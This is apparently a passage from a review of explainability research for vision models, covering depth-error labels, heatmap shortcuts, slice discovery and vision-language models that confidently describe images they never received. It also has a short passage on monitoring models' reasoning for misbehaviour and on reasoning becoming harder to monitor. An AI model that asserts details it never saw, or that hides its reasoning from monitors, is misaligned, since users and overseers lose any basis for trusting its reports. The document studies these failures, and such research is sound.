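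This result is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems, because the raters also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa. Three of the five raters were authors of the paper, and the other two took only about four seconds per region. However, kappa was still only 0.04 for the three most consistent raters, whose agreement was 0.48. People may be unable to identify the cause of a depth error from pictures of it, in which case their consensus is a poor standard for judging any labels.

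Only one of the four main image edits supported its label. Enlarging the input helped boundary regions more than it helped similar regions without the label. Enlarging the input for thin objects, brightening dark regions and adding texture to blank ones had no reliable effect. The researchers had changed the comparison regions after an earlier null result, so they call the positive finding exploratory. The null results don't rule out the other three causes, since an edit may fail to remove the cause it targets.

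The training test had the clearest result. The researchers trained Depth Anything V2 Small further and gave the regions labelled "boundary" 20% of the training penalty. As a control, they gave the same extra weight to masks of the same shapes moved to other images. On new images, the average error at annotated boundaries, as a share of the true depth, was:

- 11.4% before the extra training
- 9.3% after ordinary training
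- 9.3% with extra weight on the control regions
- 11.3% with extra weight on the diagnosed regions

Acting on the diagnosis cancelled nearly all the benefit that training brought at boundaries. Smaller weights did less harm, but the results were still worse than with the control regions. A 20% weight on textureless regions did slight harm, and lower weights made no reliable difference. On the training images, boundary weighting had greatly reduced the error in the targeted regions, so the model had learned those regions without improving at boundaries in general. The failed remedy doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong, since boundaries could cause errors that this kind of training can't fix. But an engineer who used the label to guide retraining would have got a less accurate model than ordinary training produces.

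The results also didn't support the claim about characteristic failures. Between two related models, no label showed a consistent difference across the three collections with measured depth. Between Depth Anything V2 Small and an older model, only "textureless" showed one, and the researchers don't consider it established because the label performed so badly on synthetic data.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge further limits. All the images are indoors, and in NYU an average of 42% of the pixels in a failed region have no annotation. They had scored earlier versions of their rules on the NYU test images, so the NYU results aren't independent confirmation. The training test covered one model and one collection, and updated only part of the network. The labels also describe the scene and the sensor rather than the network's computation, so even a correct "boundary" label would identify where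 a model goes wrong and what is there, but not how the model processes it.

### Tests for an explanation of a failure

The evidence on heatmaps and depth labels suggests seven tests. For the claim that a network labelled a cow "camel" because of the sand, they would work like this:

1. The explanation identifies the right output and the standard that makes it right. Someone who saw the animal can confirm that it was a cow.
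2. The cause favours the wrong output over the right one. Sand has to raise the score for "camel" more than the score for "cow".
3. The explanation depends on the network. If the same method blames the sand just as much when the network has random weights, it is describing the photograph.
4. Changing the cause changes the output, and a similar change elsewhere does not. An engineer could replace the sand with grass and, in another copy, replace an equally large patch of sky. If several causes acted together, the engineer may have to change them together.
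5. A claim about general behaviour holds for new images, and predicts failures better than the simplest cue or the base rate does. "Cows on sand become camels" needs many cows, some of them on grass.
6. People who haven't seen the explanation use its words for the same things. If they wouldn't call the ground "sand", the word will mislead them.
7. A repair based on the explanation works better than the same effort spent at random. Adding photographs of cows on sand should help more than adding the same number of other cow photographs.

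Not every explanation has to pass all seven tests. An account of a single output need not hold for new images, and an investigator may want to know the true cause even if nobody can repair it. But there is little reason to call something the cause without the fourth test or an exact calculation that can replace it.

A user given a wrong output and an explanation can carry out almost none of these tests, because they require the right answer, access to the network, or the chance to rerun it on an edited image. Even Ali and colleagues' audit can't be run in a deployed system, because it needs measured depths to compare with the model's. Users therefore depend on someone having already tested the explanation method on images like theirs.

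## Models that explain what they see in words

Vision-language models can explain their answers in words, without a heatmap. If a user uploads a chest X-ray and asks about pneumonia, the model may answer "yes" and add that there is a hazy patch in the lower right lung. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues complained about incoherent outputs that came without an explanation. Outputs are now usually coherent and often include an explanation, but the explanation may not be based on the picture, and sometimes the model gives one without having received a picture.

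### Descriptions of missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University removed the images from visual questions and sent models only the text. *Mirage* defines a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent image without expressing uncertainty or admitting to an assumption. It distinguishes this from a hallucination, which adds false details to a real task, such as an extra object in the description of a real photograph. A mirage can still be correct. For example, a model that has received no X-ray may report clear lungs for a patient whose lungs are clear.

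The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They put the questions, without the images, to models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another copy of GPT-5 judged the answers, and counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

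The models invented specific details. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supported its answer. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and its common answers included heart attack and melanoma. The prompt said that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which made a mirage more likely, but the same thing could happen when a user's upload fails.

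Most of these tests accessed the models through APIs. In the companies' consumer apps, the models detected missing images more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the apps' mirage rates to levels similar to those in the API tests.

The mirage rate also depends on the answer format the prompt requires. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that asked models about charts that had been removed. GPT-5.1 Thinking still answered about 34% of the time. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, answered 54% of the time, and 89% of the time when the prompt set a strict format, such as a single whole number. OpenAI concluded that the newer model prioritized following the format over declining to answer.

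### Right answers without pictures

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six standard sets of visual questions, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. This figure overstates how much they could infer from the text, because some guesses are correct by chance. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images with five options each, GPT-5.1 was right 44% of the time without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% expected from random guessing from both scores lowers that share to 57%.

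Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and question set, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding images. By their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on MicroVQA, where it got 32% of the questions right without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 percentage points.

The study's most extreme result came from a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It was trained, without any X-rays, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists was uneven, because the model had trained on questions from the same collection and the radiologists presumably had not. A text-only model cannot diagnose a patient from an X-ray, so the wording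 of the questions and options must have given away many answers. The model also wrote explanations, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

To get a fairer test, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three question sets. This method discards some good questions by chance, since three models guessing at random would remove 49% of MicroVQA. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because all three models got them wrong without the image.

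*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison that included three newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives averages over these three models and two older ones for six of the paper's ten question sets.

| Questions about | Answered without the image | Accuracy without the image | Accuracy with the image |
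|---|---|---|---|
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 33% | 9% | 84% |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 39% | 12% | 89% |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 48% | 31% | 67% |
| Chest X-rays, multiple choice (ReXVQA) | 75% | 61% | 74% |
| Difficult medical cases (MedXpertQA) | 80% | 41% | 43% |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 86% | 57% | 60% |

The models mostly needed the image to read a document, and without it they usually declined to answer or returned nothing. Images barely helped on the difficult medical cases, perhaps partly because the researchers cut most answers off at 128 words or word fragments. When Asadi and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro reason at length on the same kind of question, images raised its accuracy from 38% to 78%. The table's results for GPT-5.5 are also unreliable because it returned no text for 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them.

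### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. The penalty is the same whether that probability came from the image or from the wording of the question. Suppose one model makes the best possible use of the question Q and the image V, while another makes the best possible use of Q alone. Their average penalties differ by

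I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A for someone who has only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty for someone who has the image as well.

The easier an answer is to predict from the text, the less a model gains in training by using the picture. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 90% of questions about fractures, and the X-ray always shows the right answer. A model that uses the X-ray perfectly has an average penalty of 0. One that ignores it and always gives "no" a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the penalty for ignoring the X-ray would be 0.69.

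Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so training never penalizes a model for answering them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had been given the most typical image for the question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why models so often reported disease when the scan was missing. The formula compares ideal models, so it explains why training may fail to rule out a model that ignores images but does not prove that any particular model does so.

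### The image-removal test

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in reasoning that models wrote when given an image and in reasoning they wrote without one. Users therefore cannot tell whether a model used the image just by reading its reasoning. Comparing the reasoning with the image can help. If a model correctly transcribes a number plate that nobody could have guessed, it must have processed the image. But its answer to a question about the car may still be based on something else.

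Changing the image is a more direct test. For the X-ray with the hazy patch, it could go like this:

1. Ask the question several times with the real X-ray, since answers can vary from one run to the next.
2. Ask it again without the X-ray, in a new conversation and with the same wording.
3. Ask it with an X-ray of healthy lungs.
4. Ask it with a copy of the original X-ray in which someone has painted out the hazy patch.

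If the model also answers "pneumonia" without the X-ray, the text was enough to produce the answer. That doesn't prove the model ignored the X-ray when it had one, because its guess from the text and its reading of the X-ray may agree. The third step is more informative, because a model that still answers "pneumonia" for healthy lungs is not using the evidence that matters.

The fourth step tests the stated reason. An answer can depend on the image without depending on the feature named in the explanation. For example, the model may have relied on a hospital marking, as some X-ray classifiers did, and its explanation may have included the patch because radiologists mention patches. If removing the patch does not change the answer, the patch was not necessary, though another sign of pneumonia may have been sufficient.

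In the second step, the prompt should not reveal that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower on all three question sets they tried than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subject categories. Developers of question sets often use such guesses to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some.

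The researchers take the drop as a sign that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present. They may be right, but the guessing prompt also asked the model to write down its reason, so the two prompts differed in more than the missing image.

A user can carry out the first three steps without access to the network, which most tests of heatmaps require. The third step requires a second picture for which the user already knows the right answer. A radiologist has many such pictures, but someone asking about a mole on their own arm probably has none.

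### Probing the model's activations

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models for signs that an answer did not rely on the image the model had received. Nobody can observe this directly, so as a proxy they labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model declined to answer without it. They then found questions for which slight rephrasing changed the label, and trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the model's activations for these pairs of phrasings.

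The linear probes identified the label from activations in the main path through the network 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and question set, where chance is 50%. A classifier that saw only the text of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, was right 71% to 97% of the time. The labels themselves came from comparing answers with and without the image, so this probe's accuracy may partly reflect the labelling rule.

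Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If so, removing giveaway wording from the training data would help only with the first kind. They offer this as a hypothesis because their results are correlations, and they did not test whether changing the activations would change the answers.

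### Teaching a model to decline

A separate program can check whether an image fits the question before the user gets an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models, and a reduction to 7.5% with a check based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The check can catch a blank or unrelated image, but it cannot determine whether the model used an image that fits the question.

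Ahmed and colleagues instead changed the models. They took 3,000 questions and paired each with its real image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. The models, which had already been trained to match questions with the right images, learned to answer in the first case and decline in the other three. The researchers then tested 15 trained versions of ten models on 1,000 new questions. The share of blank and wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

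For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four training runs were:

| Image shown with the question | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The hardest case is a wrong image of the right kind, as would happen if a hospital's software sent the model another patient's chest X-ray. The trained model still produced a mirage for about a quarter of such images.

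The rate of false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused to answer for 44% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. The developer can adjust the balance after training, but has to decide how many unnecessary refusals to accept for each mirage prevented.

Training data had a large effect on the mirage rate. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct images raised its rate from 45% to 96%. A hospital that fine-tuned a model this way on its own scans could make the problem worse. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages for blank images but not for wrong ones. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left a mirage rate of 77%.

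The AI judge that scored the answers was too strict. On a sample that people also labelled, it counted 39% of answers as mirages, while people counted 25%. This error is too small to explain the improvement. But the training teaches a model to recognize unsuitable images, and the model can still give a false reason for its answer when the image is suitable.

### Driving models that give reasons

A driving model's stated reason can describe the road correctly and still have nothing to do with why the car braked. In 2018, Kim and colleagues published a collection of driving videos with written descriptions of each manoeuvre and reasons for it. The people who wrote the reasons had watched the videos but had not driven the cars. A model trained on such text learns which reasons an onlooker would find plausible.

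Some newer models both drive and explain their driving in words. The British company Wayve presented one, LINGO-2, in 2024. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, writes a short causal account before it plans a path, and part of its training rewards agreement between the two. Text written after a model chooses a manoeuvre can't have caused the choice, while text written before may or may not influence it. Agreement between the text and the path doesn't prove that the text influenced the path, since the same features of the scene could have produced both.

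In October 2025, Song and colleagues tested driving models that they had trained to reason in words and then plan, to see whether the written reasoning affected the plan. Planning became much worse when they removed the route information and the data about the car's own motion, but hardly changed when they removed the written reasoning. They concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of training and did not cause the plan. However, most driving is routine, so an average score could hide rare situations in which the reasoning matters.

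One could also leave the camera images alone, change "the light is red" to "the light is green" in the model's reasoning, and check whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the sentence did not help cause the braking. If it does, the stated reason is a real cause, but then a single false sentence could send the car through a red light that its camera recorded correctly.

### The case for verbal reasons

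Verbal reasons are still useful because they name a feature as well as a place, and a person can check whether the feature is there. If the model mentions a hazy patch and the radiologist finds none, the radiologist has caught an error, even without knowing the right diagnosis. The radiologist can also ask where the patch is, or what else could look like it. The replies may be made up too, but each one is another claim to check against the image.

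A mirage is easier to notice when the model describes it in words. A user who forgot to attach a photograph and gets back a detailed description of it will notice the error at once, but may not if the reply is only "yes" or "98". The strict formats in OpenAI's chart test therefore did harm both by making GPT-5.2 answer more often and by excluding the text that would have exposed the problem.

When a model explains its answer by describing what it sees, a false description gives the user good reason to distrust the answer. A true description is weaker evidence for the answer, because the model may have guessed the description from the question, or described the picture correctly but based its answer on something else.

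Programs can also check a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model looked for signs of misbehaviour and other safety-relevant properties. The second model did substantially better when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and final outputs. These tests covered general tasks, such as coding, and did not address whether a model had used an image. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4 Thinking could rarely control the style of its reasoning on request, which suggests that the model would have trouble disguising its reasoning. Later models may be harder to check this way, since OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

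## Transparency for debugging

Developers can run most of the tests users can't, and can also retrain the network. To repair a fault, they need to find a pattern across many failures, since one odd output may be an accident. They also need a cause they can change, such as the choice of training images, and evidence that changing it makes the failures rarer. Heatmaps and similar methods can suggest a cause, but finding the pattern and confirming the repair require test images with known answers.

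### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results per class from an image search engine. It scored 82% on their test set. After they balanced the training pictures better, the retrained network scored 90%. They used no more pictures per class, so the gain did not come from more data. The heatmaps had highlighted faces and hair before the change, and afterward they highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

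In the original training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so a rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right about 85.5% of the time on such pictures. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, the same rule would be right half the time. The network was right 82% of the time on that test set, so it also used other evidence. Even if it classified every male doctor and female nurse correctly, it must have classified at least 64% of the female doctors and male nurses correctly.

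The test set was at least as important to the diagnosis as the heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues had balanced it by gender, and the drop in accuracy on it had already shown that something was wrong. Counting the mistakes separately for men and women would have pointed to the same cause. The heatmaps added the detail that the network responded to faces and hair rather than, for instance, clothing. The revised paper calls the experiment a proof of concept, which seems fair.

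*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) turned this kind of diagnosis into a measure. It computes the share of heatmaps marking a face, a head, hair or gender-specific headwear that accompany a wrong prediction. Someone has to list the suspicious features first. A developer who suspects nothing may not notice a problem, because ordinary test images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) says the main reason to use explanations in debugging is that a model that is right for the wrong reasons can still get a good test score.

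### Hospital markings and a horse archive

Some of the best-known shortcuts involve chest X-rays. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other. The network had an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place metal markers.

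The researchers confirmed the problem without relying on the heatmaps. They showed that a network could identify the hospital system from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, and that ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia. When they increased the difference in pneumonia rates between two of the systems, networks did better on X-rays from those two but not on X-rays from the third.

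DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar problem in 2021 with networks that detected COVID-19. These networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and heatmaps highlighted the lungs but also text at the edges of the images. The researchers then swapped the text markers between X-rays, which changed the network's output. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it tests the suspected cause directly. By contrast, *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias with Bias-regularized Learning* (2019) suggests from two randomly chosen sets of heatmaps that an X-ray network may be using irrelevant tags.

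Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the clearest case of a shortcut in 2019. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection carried the source tag of a horse photography archive. The researchers made heatmaps for many horse pictures and grouped them by similarity, and in one group the tag was the most important region. Removing the tag from such a picture made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the car a horse. The classifier was an older kind, not a deep network, so shortcuts, like failures without warning, also occur outside deep learning.

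All these models are now obsolete, but the problem of hidden shortcuts still matters in medicine. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) observes that regulators around the world are approving medical systems whose reasoning remains opaque.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A heatmap that reveals a known shortcut may not reveal an unknown one. To measure how well explanations expose faults, researchers have to introduce the faults themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) made training pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could then classify pictures of sky or bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the shortcut.

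Most heatmaps exposed the model's reliance on the background. Of 15 methods, 13 produced heatmaps with a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 to an ideal one that marked only the background, while the other two scored below 0.1. But people did not make good use of what heatmaps showed. In a separate test with dog breeds, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

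With two of the three heatmap methods, participants gave a sound model a median rating of 4 and a model with a planted shortcut a 2. With integrated gradients, they gave both a 3. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not mark the part they expected, but they did not clearly reject the model. They did reject a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. People who couldn't judge the predictions themselves, for example because they were looking at an unfamiliar kind of scan, might have paid more attention to the heatmaps.

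A second set of experiments dealt with shortcuts that the user does not suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

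reliance = share of these images that the network now assigns to the shortcut's class

They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this share was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and every planted shortcut. The table shows how closely heatmaps of images with the tag resembled an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag.

| Heatmap method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, sound network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, sound network |
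|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods found the tag, but they also marked it when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal heatmap better for the sound network than for the faulty one. A developer who saw these heatmaps could easily try to repair a fault that did not exist. (The scores are structural similarities, which Binder and colleagues have criticized, so small differences between them mean little.)

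A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without it, where no heatmap can mark it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the similarity between the faulty network's heatmaps and the sound network's was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods. The heatmaps did differ, but a developer normally has no sound network for comparison and would not know what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some may.

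The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it, because heatmaps show where a feature is, and blur is a quality of a region rather than an object in it. Some real shortcuts are similarly hard to locate. MIT's *Marzyeh research* describes chest X-ray models that could predict a patient's race, gender and age. Most of these models were more accurate for some groups than for others. A heatmap highlighting the lungs would look reasonable whether the network was using signs of disease or of age.

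Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog classifiers from 1 to 5. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides heatmaps, the study tested a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user supplies. Without a warning, the faulty model's median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each type of explanation, so the explanations lowered the rating but not enough to make people reject the model. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median down to 2.

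TCAV requires the user to name the concept, so this success depends on already suspecting the right one. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can test this more simply by adding the tag to other images and counting how many labels change, as the researchers did to check their own networks.

### Grouping failures

Slice discovery starts from the failures instead of the explanations. An error slice is a group of images that have something in common and on which a model does consistently worse. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) expresses this as a comparison within one class:

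error rate with the attribute ≫ error rate without the attribute

For example, suppose a classifier gets 60 of 100 cows on sand wrong but only 5 of 100 other cows. "Cows on sand" would then be an error slice. Early methods usually found slices like this:

1. Run the model on labelled images and collect the failures.
2. Use a model such as CLIP to turn each failed image into a vector, so that similar images have similar vectors.
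3. Group the vectors into clusters.
4. Describe each cluster in words.

*FailureAtlas* (2025) points out that such a search is limited to the images in the test set, and that it is hard to isolate the exact factor behind a failure. If the test set has no cows on snow, the search can't reveal whether the model fails on them. And if people tend to photograph cows on beaches from a distance, the model may fail on those images because the cows appear small, not because of the beach. A slice shows the developer a pattern, but to find the cause, the developer still has to change one factor at a time.

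Some slices also appear by chance. Suppose a model gets 10% of images wrong at random, and a program checks 1,000 irrelevant attributes, each present in 20 images. On average, 43 of the attributes will have an error rate of at least 25%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of candidates, which developers have to validate separately. The simplest way is to collect new images with the attribute and count the errors again.

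Newer methods give developers more information about failures. The medical framework also uses written reports and other records, so it can look for attributes such as the angle from which a technician took an X-ray. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a concept bottleneck model to distinguish failures where the model gets a concept wrong, such as detecting a hump on a cow, from those where it gets the concepts right but misclassifies a rare combination of them. A developer might fix the first kind with better examples of humps and the second with more pictures of the rare combination. The method requires training an extra model with a suitable list of concepts, and the paper leaves repairing the slices it finds to future work.

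Object detectors pose a further difficulty because one image can contain both successes and failures. A detector may find every car in a street scene and miss a cyclist behind a pole. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates hypotheses about such failures and uses a vision-language model to check them against regions of the image. It also provides real failures that experts have annotated, which researchers can use to test whether a method finds the right slices. The check is only as reliable as the vision-language model, which may describe things that aren't there. SemanticLens doesn't need a set of failures because it searches the network's units for unwanted concepts, but a unit that responds to such a concept may not have caused any mistakes.

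### Automated audits

Automated audits can generate questions and images that an existing test set lacks. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained one vision-language model to find the weaknesses of another. Given a photograph, this auditor writes a difficult question about it, an instruction for editing it, or a description from which an image generator makes a new picture. The target model and a group of other models then answer. The auditor receives a reward of 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the group's, and 0 otherwise.

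This procedure assumes that the target is usually wrong when the other models agree with each other but not with it. To check the results, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the generated questions, and people reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. Of 20,000 attempts on PaliGemma2-3B, a small Google model, 91.1% exposed a real error. Without the training, the auditor's rate was 21.4%. These figures measure how well the auditor finds hard cases, and ordinary users would see far fewer errors.

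The audit found more than 20 types of failure. The 28-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma2 did worse than the 3-billion-parameter version at counting and recognizing colours, and it invented more details. Small changes to irrelevant objects also made the larger model answer incorrectly in cases where the smaller one stayed correct. Another model, Gemma 3, summarized the cause of each failure and named its category. A developer should test such summaries before acting on them, since most of Ali and colleagues' plausible labels for depth errors failed when tested.

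Liu and colleagues then retrained the models with the auditor's questions and images. On questions about diagrams, PaliGemma2-3B improved from 76.0% to 85.3% and overtook the 28-billion-parameter version. Gemma 3 4B improved from 67.6% to 75.0% on a general test, according to the paper's results table, although its introduction gives 73.8%.

It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement. For PaliGemma2, the researchers generated one new example for every original one, while the comparison model trained on the originals alone. The retrained model therefore had more data and could also learn from the answers of larger models in the group. More data can't be the whole explanation, because some kinds of generated examples made performance worse. A fairer control would add the same number of generated examples without targeting the model's weaknesses.

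*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 much stronger models on 522 image and video questions that people find easy, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People got 93.1% right, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. The researchers sorted 8,573 failed answers into eleven causes. Errors about what was visible made up 53% of the failures, errors about what the scene implied 41%, and errors of logic only 5%. The most common of the eleven causes was missing a decisive visual cue, at 21%.

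When at least five models failed on the same question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. So switching to another company's model would often not help, and neither would comparing several models to detect mistakes, as Liu and colleagues' auditor does. But the study did not test whether addressing any of the eleven causes would reduce the failures. Its percentages apply to questions chosen to require inference, and a pedestrian detector would have a different mix of causes.

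### Training on explanations

Once developers have found a shortcut, they can try to correct the explanation itself. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the evidence that a network should use, and training minimizes

classification penalty + λ × explanation penalty

where λ sets how much the marked evidence counts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether this changes a network's behaviour or only its heatmaps.

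The researchers pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the garment in 95% of the training images. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random, and compared two approaches:

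- Two penalties acted on the heatmap. One penalized importance outside the garment, and the other penalized any mismatch between the heatmap and the garment's outline.
- Two penalties used altered images. One trained the network to name the garment with everything else blanked out, and the other penalized confident answers when the garment was missing.

The heatmap penalties increased the share of importance on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. The penalty for confident answers without a garment rarely helped.

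Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images with only the garment and images with only the shortcut. Training on the garment alone was the most reliable way to make a network depend more on the garment. It worked best against the coloured square and strong background shortcuts, which disappear when the rest of the image is blanked out. It was less effective against the tint, which also covers the garment.

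An ordinary test set could have led a developer to reject these repairs. When the test images contained the same shortcut as the training images, the repairs often lowered accuracy, because relying on the shortcut helps a network classify such images. The benefit appears only on images that break the link between shortcut and class, such as the pictures of female doctors and male nurses.

Improving the network's behaviour did not always make its heatmaps more faithful. With the strongest background shortcut, training on the garment alone improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the background, but all six heatmap methods became less faithful. When the researchers combined all four penalties against the coloured square, the heatmaps apparently shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour did, which made the repair look more complete than it was. For the same reason, the white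 coats and stethoscopes highlighted in Selvaraju and colleagues' later heatmaps are weaker evidence of a repair than the rise in accuracy from 82% to 90%.

The images were artificial. The researchers also chose λ by accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on fresh data. They caution against dismissing heatmap penalties altogether, since these can help when the marked evidence does determine the right answer. In medicine, a developer may not be able to blank out a shortcut such as the type of scanner, because it affects the whole image. The remaining option is to collect training images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, which worked in the example of the doctors and nurses.

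## Transparency for appropriate trust

A user deciding whether to act on a single output can't run a developer's tests. An explanation helps the user if it makes right outputs easier to tell from wrong ones. In most experiments, heatmaps have done this poorly, although people like having them.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system. A system is trustworthy if it does the task well enough, under the conditions at hand, to deserve that trust. People may trust a bad classifier because its display is polished, or stop trusting a good one after a single embarrassing mistake. A review cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* therefore recommends appropriate trust (relying on the system only where it is right) rather than maximum trust.

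Researchers can't observe trust directly, but they can count how often people accept wrong outputs (overreliance) and reject right ones (underreliance). *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that both can harm patients.

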